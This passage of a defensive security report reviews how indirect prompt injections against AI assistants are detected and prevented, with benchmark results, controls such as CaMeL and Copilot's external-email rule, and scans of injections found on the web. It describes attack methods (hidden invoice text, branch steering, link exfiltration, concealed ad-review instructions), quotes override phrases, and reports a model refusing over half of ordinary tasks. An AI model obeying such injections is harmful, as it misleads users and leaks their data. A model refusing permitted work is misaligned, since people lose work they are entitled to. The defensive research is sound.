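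The effect on detection was smaller. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the retrained probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. The new classifier caught 91% even when trained on the old data. In applications absent from training, the retrained probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. Detection rates in the training applications may also be inflated, because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker accounts and a probe could learn to recognise them.

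The same training data improved a simple classifier that used only the text, cutting its false alarm rate on harmless notices from 81% to 4% in familiar applications. This is useful to companies that rent their assistants, because they usually can't run probes.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Companies receive plenty of harmless text about instructions, passwords and AI. The NotInject benchmark tests for false alarms on such text with 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA, and it flagged 65.2% of the NotInject prompts in their test. After they added other NotInject prompts to its training data as harmless examples, it flagged 0.6%. Its F1 score on BIPIA fell from 0.770 to 0.730.

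Hashmi and colleagues took their training and test prompts from the same collection. Shire and Kim tested whether the benefit of training on extra harmless examples extends to other prompts. They used 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects close to security, writing 600 themselves and taking 872 from public collections. The extra training nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written, but left most of the false alarms on the public ones. Hashmi and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 0.6% is therefore probably too optimistic for harmless messages from other sources.

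One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data, but it wrongly flagged about a third of the public prompts. They then tried every threshold for three types of detector. No threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher limited false alarms to 10% of the public prompts. The lowest average false-alarm rate for any type at that F1 was 22.6%. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so ordinary mail should produce fewer false alarms.

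Hashmi and colleagues' full email method, which adds checks against the user's request, can miss many attacks when its threshold is strict. At a setting that flagged 2.1% of the NotInject prompts, it had an average F1 of 0.406 over five benchmarks, against 0.216 for the best of five existing detectors, but it caught only 2.3% of 1,272 attacks on agents in a benchmark from Nvidia. At a looser setting, meant for sending items to human reviewers, it caught all of those attacks but flagged 27.7% of the NotInject prompts.

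### Misses with near-total confidence

A company might hope that missed attacks at least receive borderline scores, so that staff could review the uncertain cases. *Confidently Wrong* tested this with ProtectAI v2 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2. It set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text, including BIPIA's emails and tables. If p is the probability of an attack that the detector assigns, the measure of confidence is

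severity = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

A severity of 1 means that the detector assigned a zero probability of attack to every attack it missed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the test, but severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to calculate it. The three detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of planted instructions that changed the assistant's behaviour without harmful wording, such as a command to answer in code.

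The severity figures are high partly because the thresholds were very low, between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004, its severity cannot fall below 0.996. The scores themselves are more useful evidence. Missed attacks typically scored between 0.001 and 0.007, well below most of the thresholds, so sending only uncertain items to a human would have recovered few of these attacks.

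Moving the threshold did not help either. When *Confidently Wrong* reset each detector's threshold to flag 1% of BIPIA's harmless items, the detectors missed between 68% and all of the attacks in the combinations it reported. ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.44 on these items, which is worse than guessing. Another experiment varied an instruction's content and setting separately. The detectors gave near-zero scores to harmlessly worded instructions inside documents, even though they were planted there to change what the AI did.

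The usual check on a detector's probabilities can fail to show this because it compares scores with outcomes over all items, most of which are harmless. When the larger Prompt Guard 2 was tested on scams and misinformation planted in documents, its average error was 0.06 over all items and 0.91 over the attacks alone. The documents in these tests had a median length of only about 19 tokens, so the results may not apply to full-length emails.

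### How the question changes a judge's results

LLM judges avoided some of the classifiers' weaknesses. *Confidently Wrong* also tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, asking it whether each item contained a prompt injection. With a threshold set on standalone prompts, the judge missed 80.5% of the behaviour-changing instructions. But its AUROC on them was 0.91, which means it usually scored attacks above harmless items, so a better threshold could catch some of the attacks it missed.

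Liu used the same model as a judge on BIPIA and got a weaker result, with an AUROC of 0.81. Liu's question to the judge referred to the user's request, unlike the one in *Confidently Wrong*, and the two studies counted different things as attacks. *Confidently Wrong* excluded BIPIA instructions such as recommending a book, on the grounds that a detector may be right to ignore them, while Liu included unrelated requests of this kind. Before a company can measure its own detector, it has to decide whether a harmless instruction planted in an email counts as an attack.

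A judge's detection rate depends on its prompt as well as its model. Fomin tested the same judge model with four versions of the prompt. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the overall false-positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. When told to act as a security analyst, the judge caught 93% of indirect injections but also flagged 91.1% of harmless BIPIA emails.

Larger judges may do much better. Hashmi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which caught 75% of the Nvidia attacks while flagging fewer than 2% of the NotInject prompts. All these judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so a company could probably get better results from a current model at a higher price.

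### Injections written like ordinary business text

Munirathinam tested prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on fifty business documents: emails, meeting notes, wiki pages, incident reports and specifications. Thirty contained an injection written in the same calm tone as the surrounding text. Attackers have good reason to write this way, for example to sound like a supplier when writing to an accounts department. Munirathinam first posted the paper in April 2026 and added this test in July.

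With its trained classifier switched off, prompt-shield caught 22 of the 30 injections and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. It caught all 18 injections meant to steal data, change the AI's role or misuse a tool, but three of the six meant to override instructions and one of the six requests for the system prompt, which read most like legitimate requests from an operator.

One component of the detector looks for sudden changes in writing style. It had a perfect F1 score of 1.0 on an earlier set of documents, but caught none of the 30 malicious documents in the new set. Munirathinam had built the earlier set knowing how the component worked, and its documents contained commands in capital letters. The new test is too small to give precise rates for the full detector. On documents like these, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%, and its false-positive rate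 from 3% to 30%. Software also generated the documents from templates, so they vary less than real ones.

Some attacks contain no instruction. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which an outsider tries to corrupt a task the agent is already doing. In one, a buyer asks for a refund on a damaged item. The platform's record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the authorised total as $1,074.99. The user has told the agent to take the amount from the platform's record, so the buyer has no authority to set it.

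The Amazon researchers tested a defence in which a language model looks for injected text in each tool output and removes it. With two of the agent models, the defence completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks that instructed the agent to pursue a particular outcome, but only 26% to 34% of those that made a false claim about the current facts or about what a figure meant. Across all five models, with the defence in place, the instructions succeeded 2.4% of the time, and the two kinds of false claim succeeded 9.5% and 12.1% of the time.

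This is close to the limit of what a text detector can do. If the invoice contained the false sentence "the balance of 4,200 euros is due today", nothing in the wording would show that it was false. Someone would have to check it against the contract or the purchase order. Many researchers would call such a sentence misinformation, but Zhang and colleagues at Amazon count it as an injection when it presents as settled something that its source has no authority to decide. AgentDojo's attacks are all explicit instructions, so a high score on it does not show whether a detector can catch false claims.

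### Two detectors across three studies

Three of the studies tested ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections. Liu and *Confidently Wrong* set thresholds to give a 1% false-positive rate on harmless items from the same benchmark. The table gives their figures for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. Fomin measured false-positive rates of 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2 and 4.2% for ProtectAI v2.

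| Study and injections | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu: AgentDojo | 69.4% | 0.5% |
| Liu: τ-bench | 57.9% | 10.1% |
| Liu: BIPIA | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| *Confidently Wrong*: BIPIA, scams and misinformation | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| *Confidently Wrong*: BIPIA, changes of behaviour | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Fomin: indirect injections from several datasets | 37.3% | 8% |

ProtectAI v2 performed poorly in all three tests. Prompt Guard 2's results varied much more, which fits its focus on explicit instruction overrides, since these are typical of AgentDojo and less common in BIPIA.

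Liu and *Confidently Wrong* report different false alarm rates for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, mostly because they used different thresholds. Liu used the default of 0.5 and found that the model flagged 0.1% of ordinary text. *Confidently Wrong* first used 0.004, the level that gave 1% false positives on standalone prompts, and found that the model flagged 14.5% of harmless BIPIA items.

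### Conditions that the tests left out

None of these studies ran a detector on a company's live mail. The harmless emails in Liu's and Fomin's tests come from Enron, which went bankrupt in 2001, so they don't include newsletters about AI, modern marketing templates or messages written for an assistant to read, any of which might raise the false-positive rate. Liu did not test commercial detectors available only as online services, and none of the studies covers the filters in Microsoft Defender, Copilot or Gemini. All the main results come from fixed attacks, so they overstate how much a detector would catch once attackers adapted to it.

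Most of the tests are also too small to measure the low false-positive rates that matter when attacks are rare. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but a detector with a true rate of almost 0.9% could do the same by luck. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless items without a false alarm. On Liu's 7,504 passages of ordinary text, Horizon-Labs flagged 1.1%, which would mean about 11,000 false alerts in a million messages. Fomin's collection is large enough to measure much lower rates, but Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4% of the harmless items in it.

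A company could run a detector in audit mode to measure the false-positive rate on its own mail and tool outputs. To measure the detection rate as well, the company would have to plant test injections in the kinds of emails and documents it handles, including some injections that make false claims in an ordinary business tone.

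## Tests of preventive controls and what they cost

Most preventive controls can stop an injection even when nothing in its wording shows that it is an attack, but they usually also stop the assistant from doing some work it could do before. Tests of these controls therefore measure both attack success, which is the share of injections that achieve the attacker's goal, and task completion, which is the share of tasks that the assistant finishes correctly.

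### Keeping external email out of Copilot

Since June 2026, Microsoft has offered a preview of a rule that stops Copilot from using any email from outside the company. The rule is part of data loss prevention (DLP), a system that lets administrators control what happens to company information. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* explains how it works:

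1. An administrator creates a DLP policy for Copilot and switches on the block for external email.
2. The service compares the domain of each email's sender, the part of the address after the @ sign, with the list of domains that belong to the company.
3. If the domain is not on the list, Copilot cannot find, summarise or otherwise use the email.
4. The email stays in the mailbox, where employees can read it as usual.

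Collab365's *Purview keeps external email out of Copilot answers* points out that the rule does not inspect the body of the email, so rewording an attack makes no difference. When Office 365 IT Pros tried the rule on a message from Google about payments, Copilot could no longer find the message, although it was still in the inbox. If the clerk asked Copilot what came in overnight, the summary would leave out the false demand in the supplier's invoice, but it would also leave out the invoice itself.

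The rule also applies to emails that arrived before the administrator switched it on, so employees may suddenly get a different answer to the same question. According to Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention to restrict processing external emails*, the rule covers custom agents that companies build in Copilot Studio and publish to Copilot. It is off by default. Microsoft moved the general release from January to June 2027, according to its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), a notice updated in November.

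Companies that work closely with outside partners lose the most. The rule treats sister companies as external if they run separate Microsoft 365 systems, even if those systems are formally linked. Office 365 IT Pros suggests using groupings called administrative units to apply the block only to likely targets, such as executives. However, according to Microsoft's older documentation, DLP policies for Copilot don't support these units, so a company should test whether they work before relying on them.

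Injections can still reach Copilot from a colleague's hijacked account, a shared file or a web page. If a colleague forwards the supplier's invoice, the new message comes from an internal domain, so the hidden sentence would probably get through too. Monitoring has to cover these routes. The table compares the rule with Defender's quarantine, which works only if Defender detects an injection in the message.

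| | External-email rule | Content-based quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The sender's domain | The content of the message |
| Misses | Injections in internal email, files and web pages | Injections that the filter does not recognise |
| False alarms | Every harmless external email, by design | Harmless emails that resemble attacks |
| Lost function | Copilot's help with all outside mail | The whole email, until an administrator releases it |
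| Evidence of an attack | None | A labelled detection that analysts can search for |

Suppose a company receives a million external emails, 8 of which contain injections. The rule keeps all 8 away from Copilot, along with 999,992 harmless ones. A filter with an 82% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would quarantine six or seven of the injections and about 10,000 harmless emails. The rule affects far more messages, but each of the filter's false positives is more serious because the employee does not receive the email.

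Under the rule, an accounts department would lose much of the benefit of an assistant because most of its work arrives from outside. Staff who use Copilot mainly on internal documents would lose less. A company can run both controls, in which case the filter logs attacks that the rule alone would have stopped without a record.

### Marking outside text

Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking untrusted text, leaves the email in the prompt but makes its origin clearer to the model. Microsoft describes three versions:

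- **Delimiting** puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** puts a special symbol between the words, as in "Invoice^for^4,200^euros".
- **Encoding** rewrites the text in a scheme such as Base64, which the model can decode.

In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. The assistant can still use every email, so this restricts it much less than the external-email rule does. The versions differ in ease of setup, how well they prevent injection and how much they affect the assistant's work.

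Spotlighting makes an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out, because the model still reads the attacker's words. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) groups it with other defences that rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. Marking text as data also doesn't protect against false information. A model that treats an invoice as data may still repeat its false claim that payment is due today. Monitoring has to catch both the instructions the model still follows and the false claims it repeats.

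### Removing hidden text and unsafe links

A filter can remove invisible text, such as the white, zero-sized sentence in the invoice, before the model reads the email. It would also remove harmless hidden text, such as the preview lines of marketing emails, but few people would miss those in a summary. A detector would still have to find injections in visible text.

Blocking unsafe links works even after the model has completely followed an injection, but it also removes some outside images and links from the assistant's answers. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw that let attackers steal data through an image's web address, Microsoft blocked this method. It then looked for variants and also blocked the creation of certain untrusted links.

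The protection covers only the routes the company has closed. Microsoft notes that an assistant with tools can also leak data by writing to a public code repository. It could even leak a single bit of information by making or not making a tool call whose effect the attacker can see. Monitoring therefore needs to cover the assistant's tool calls as well as its links.

### Limited permissions

An assistant normally has the same access rights as its user, so an injection could reach everything the user can. Limiting permissions reduces what a successful attack can do. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends giving agents only the privileges a task needs and removing them after each use. An assistant that can read the clerk's mail but not send any could still put a false line in her summary, but it could not forward the supplier's bank details.

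Some research systems check permissions at every tool call. Progent, for example, enforces fine-grained limits on an agent's privileges. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent with another permission system, APC, on the AgentDojo benchmark, and no attack succeeded against either. While under attack, agents using Progent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the workspace tasks, and agents using APC completed 58.8% and 86.7%.

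Progent did less well in *SecureClaw* (2026), where at least 20 of 629 AgentDojo attacks (about 3%) got past it. The agent completed 59 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. The two studies connected Progent to the benchmark in different ways. A permission system's results also depend on its policies, since a loose policy can allow an action that a strict one would block.

Permissions can't stop an attacker from misusing an action that the task requires. An agent that pays invoices needs the right to make payments, and an injection may change the amount or the account number within the company's limits. Monitoring, or a person who checks the payment, has to catch that misuse.

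### User confirmation

In a confirmation step, the assistant prepares an action and the user decides whether it goes ahead. Microsoft's example is Copilot in Outlook, which can draft an email that the user must approve and send. If an injection adds a stranger to the recipients, the user has a chance to notice.

The assistant has to ask for confirmation at the right moments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94% on a general confirmation test, and almost 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages, according to the post *GPT 5.5* on the blog thezvi. According to the same post, these results may not carry over to risky actions that the developers did not think to test.

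Approval prompts also work only if users read them. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts, according to the security company Penligent. This suggests that people get used to clicking yes, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Most of the requests were probably legitimate, though, so users would not necessarily approve 93% of attacks. Asking only about payments, new recipients and other serious actions should help, because users would see fewer prompts.

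Asking the clerk to confirm the payment would do little to stop it, because she believes from her summary that it is urgent and would approve it. A second person who compares the payment with the purchase order has evidence that doesn't depend on the summary. Monitoring is still needed to catch the actions that users approve by mistake, and the log should record who approved each action.

### Keeping outside text away from planning

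The strongest guarantees come from designs in which the part of the system that chooses actions never reads outside text. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's idea of using two language models, one with access to tools and one without. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, CaMeL works in four steps:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
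2. Software runs the program and stores whatever the tools return in variables. The planning model never sees their contents.
3. If the program needs someone to read the text, for example to summarise an email, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. The software tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call it can check a security policy, such as a ban on emailing private data to people who have no right to read it.

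Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of her mail and the invoice contains an instruction to forward the supplier's bank details. The program has steps to fetch and summarise messages but no step to send one, and the injection cannot add that step. CaMeL gives much less protection against the original hidden sentence, because the second model still reads it and may put "urgent payment" in the summary, as the attacker intended.

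#### When agents pass work to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In their demonstration, where every agent used CaMeL, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, summarised them, and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents safely handled an injection in the database as data, but the coordinator put the summary containing it inside the instruction to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the injected text as part of a trusted request, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

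They also proved that this weakness is general. An agent that reads untrusted data has at least one other agent above or below it. If users can make ordinary requests in which one agent's findings become part of another's instructions, some request will let the untrusted data influence the second agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents one channel for instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and a separate channel for data, which it does not read. The software keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel. Its developers tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacks for each model.

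| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro results are the most informative because those models were vulnerable without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so its results don't measure what CaMeL adds. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks, and it may have failed the attackers' tasks for the same reason. *Bounded Agents* avoids this difficulty in tests of APC by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already followed the injected instructions.

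#### How much work CaMeL loses

Estimates of how much preventive controls reduce task completion vary widely. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models in the table, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for the two strongest. Better models are likely to write better plans, so these losses may continue to shrink.

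In *SecureClaw*'s test, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw*'s own system let a few attacks through, but the agent completed 59 of the tasks. With that system, the agent still reads each result before choosing its next step, as agents usually do.

Part of the difference between studies may come from the setup. A CaMeL planner has to write instructions for handling a tool's output before seeing it, so it needs an exact description of what the output will look like. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions to every tool and found them necessary for reasonable performance. A company would have to add them to its own tools, but only once for each.

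The kind of task matters at least as much. *ATrust* (2026) tested CaMeL with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old and fairly weak model. CaMeL reduced completion of banking tasks from 62.5% to 56.3%, but completion of travel tasks fell from 55% to 5%, probably because an agent planning travel has to read about hotels and restaurants before it can decide what to do. Attack success on travel tasks was 0.7% with or without CaMeL, while on banking tasks CaMeL cut it from 18.8% to zero.

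Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case, since each click changes what they see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan, including alternatives, before looking at the screen. With the larger commercial models, it kept at most 57% of its normal performance, even given five attempts at each task.

#### What separation leaves exposed

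Outside text can still influence which of the planned alternatives an agent follows. Researchers call this branch steering. If the clerk asks an agent to flag any overdue invoice, the plan must include a step that flags invoices. An attacker cannot add an action, but can make an invoice look overdue. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks using falsified data succeeded 23% to 25% of the time against two versions of CaMeL, compared with 49% without CaMeL.

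CaMeL therefore narrows what monitoring has to detect, but the remaining task is difficult. A phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" matters less because it cannot change the plan. It is harder to tell whether a date, an amount or an account number is true, and a company has to check these against its own records.

### Models trained to resist injection

Developers also train models to ignore injections, which requires no setup by the customer and usually removes little functionality. They publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany major releases. Attackers can keep trying, so the number of attempts behind each figure matters. The table gives results from Gray Swan's benchmark, which Schneier on Security quoted in July 2026.

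| Model | Developer | Success on 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | – | 16.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | OpenAI | – | 20.8% |

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the new model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

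OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 give a similar figure for a single attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three versions of the model. Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker worked on Sol about 0.05% of the time. Sol was the weakest of the three against OpenAI's indirect attacks but the strongest on Gray Swan's benchmark, so small differences between models are a poor basis for choosing which one to buy.

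Google's model card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute attack success rates, according to the news site VentureBeat. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a listing of benchmark results from May 2026, lists attack success rates of 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Results also vary with the model's task, so a company that connects a model to email and a browser cannot rely on a result from coding. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

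Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score of zero may reflect the particular attacks in their benchmark. They cite large-scale tests in which people adapted their attacks and found some that worked on every leading model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Gray Swan, the major AI companies and the US and UK governments' AI institutes, ran a large public competition to find indirect injections.

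Resistance to prompt injection can also make a model less useful. In a benchmark by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, although none contained an attack. The researchers suspect that the model associated the well-known test environment with prompt injection. If so, such false alarms might be much rarer in real work. Monitoring is still needed for the occasional attack that works, which can be hard to spot because a model that follows an injection may not report anything unusual.

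### Lost function compared

| Control | Attack success in tests | Lost function |
|---|---|---|
| External-email rule | No published test; closes one channel | All AI help with outside mail |
| Spotlighting | Lower, without a guarantee | Small; depends on the version |
| Removing hidden text and links | No published rate; closes specific routes | Hidden text, some images and links |
| Limited permissions | From 0% to at least 3% with Progent | Any action that the policy forbids |
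| User confirmation | Depends on the user's attention | Time, and tasks that must wait for an answer |
| CaMeL designs | 0% to 0.7% for injected instructions; about a quarter for false data | About 13 points of task completion with strong models; 50 in the worst case |
| Resistant models | 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, for Opus 5 | Occasional refusals |

Preventive controls disrupt some kinds of work more than others. The external-email rule has almost no effect on questions about internal policy, but it makes questions about a supplier's message impossible to answer. A benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to how much a control would disrupt a particular department. The company could test this by running a sample of employees' existing requests with and without the control and counting how many stop working.

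### Assistants that must act on outside content

If a CaMeL design can bring attack success close to zero, a company may have little need to pay for detectors for some tasks. For example, when an employee asks an assistant to send yesterday's minutes to a named colleague, the request contains the whole plan, so nothing in an outsider's email has to influence it.

For many useful requests, however, the agent cannot plan the right actions without reading the emails. Suppose the clerk tells it to "deal with the overnight mail". One customer wants a copy of a receipt, another wants to move a meeting, and a supplier has sent a new invoice. The company can let the planner read the emails, which exposes the planner to injections. It can limit the emails to choosing among a few approved actions, which still allows branch steering. Or it can have the clerk approve each step, which loses much of the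 time the agent was supposed to save.

Browser agents face the same problem, because they have to read a page to know what to click. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards. After Anthropic added input scanning and action blocking, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. With that sample size, the true rate could be as high as about 2%, but the result suggests that detection can add protection even to a very resistant model. Microsoft advises companies to assume that some injections will succeed and to combine several kinds of control. It acknowledges that combining controls adds complexity, slows responses and causes some false alarms.

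Detection also matters because an attacker whose failures go unnoticed can keep trying. Preventive controls can help with detection if they record what they block. If the clerk asks for a summary and a permission check stops her assistant from emailing an unknown address, the blocked email is a sign of trouble however the injection was worded. Badly written policies would also cause false alarms, but ordinary summaries should rarely trigger this alarm.

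## Scans of the public web

Several teams have searched web archives and live pages to learn which injections people actually publish and how rare they are, because laboratory benchmarks contain attacks that researchers planted. Their results give a company some idea of how often a web filter would raise an alert and how often the alert would be right.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 crawl from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as www.example.com). They searched it for their 3,963 phrases. Two reviewers then grouped the matches that had the same surroundings and judged whether each text worked as an instruction to an AI or only described one. The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected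 machines, to reach servers that Common Crawl may miss.

| Source | Phrase matches | Confirmed injections | Pages with an injection | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| Total | 31,206 | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

Only the Common Crawl row can show how common injections are, because the researchers searched the other two services specifically for pages containing the phrases. The rate was about 8 per million pages and 11 per million hosts. The page count overstates the number of authors, since a site's operator can put the same line on every page. Affected hosts averaged 34 such pages each.

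Reviewers confirmed about half of all matches, but the share depended on where the phrase appeared. Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in an HTTP header as real. Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of a page, and browsers do not display them, so an override phrase there is very unlikely to be an accident. Headers supplied 5,408 of the Common Crawl injections. Without them, about 6,700 of the remaining 22,500 matches (30%) were real, so about 70% of the matches from a filter that searched only page content would have been false.

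### Who writes the injections, and why

The same few texts appear repeatedly. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the confirmed injections into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of cases. The most common is a command for the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Another, a request to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the study. Almost every one of these hosts had it on only one page, which looks more like the work of one operator or one piece of software than of a thousand separate authors.

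| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore your instructions and do something else |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
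| Stealing information | 13 | 10 | Reveal your system prompt |

An injection can have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. The disruptive group includes 157 injections with destructive commands, such as deleting a database. These and the 13 attempts at theft make up about 1% of confirmed injections and roughly one in 180 phrase matches. A security team that investigated every match would spend nearly all its time on pranks, protests against AI crawlers and quotations.

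In the Common Crawl sample, 81% of injections came from the site's own operator. Another 18% were in material that outsiders placed on a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and under 2% were in user comments and other posts. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, although job, shopping and web-hosting sites had higher rates even near the top of the ranking.

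### Hidden text and what models did with it

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page's code or headers that a browser never displays. These include comments and structured data, a machine-readable summary that many sites provide for search engines. Khodayari and colleagues opened the other pages in a browser and found that 1,583 injections had disappeared since the crawl. Most of those still present were hidden by formatting, for example as text in the background colour, and only 236 were plainly visible. In total, at least 87% of the injections were invisible to a reader.

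To test whether the injections worked, the researchers chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
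| Full response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text did worst, at 8.0%. In HTML, a model can see that a passage sits in a comment or an invisible box, whereas in plain text the same passage looks like any other sentence on the page. Some runs failed because the pages were too long for the model, and Khodayari and colleagues warn against reading the low rates for HTML as resistance. But leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, so page length does not seem to explain most of the difference. It may explain some, because the small models were both the easiest to fool and the most likely to fail on long pages.

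In six runs the model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway, for instance by switching to German. A warning in an AI's answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the injection. The test covered only summaries, and many of the injections asked for something silly, so it is weak evidence of how an agent that can make payments would behave.

### Scans by security companies

Google searched several monthly Common Crawl archives, each of two to three billion pages, for prompt injections and published the results in April 2026. Software first searched for well-known phrases. Gemini then assessed the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the document, and finally people reviewed the results.

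Most of the prompts Google found were harmless or commercial. Some site owners wanted an AI to change its tone or add useful context to a summary. Others wanted it to recommend their business, and at least one of these prompts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. One site owner tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files, but these were crude and mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

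Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in Google's malicious category rose by 32%. Google gives no counts, so this could mean a few dozen extra pages or several thousand. Two data points three months apart are also weak evidence for a trend.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reported on its own search of live sites for phrases such as "If you are an LLM". The injections it found ranged from a consultant's sales pitch to full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across several domains as a sign of organised tools.

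Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published more alarming findings in March 2026. From the company's monitoring of web pages, it described 12 cases briefly and a thirteenth, a scam advertisement for "military glasses", in detail. The advertisement's page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad, hidden by methods including tiny type, encoded text and translation into several languages. A script on the page decoded one instruction and inserted it only after a delay, so that a scanner reading the original code would miss it. Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-review system.

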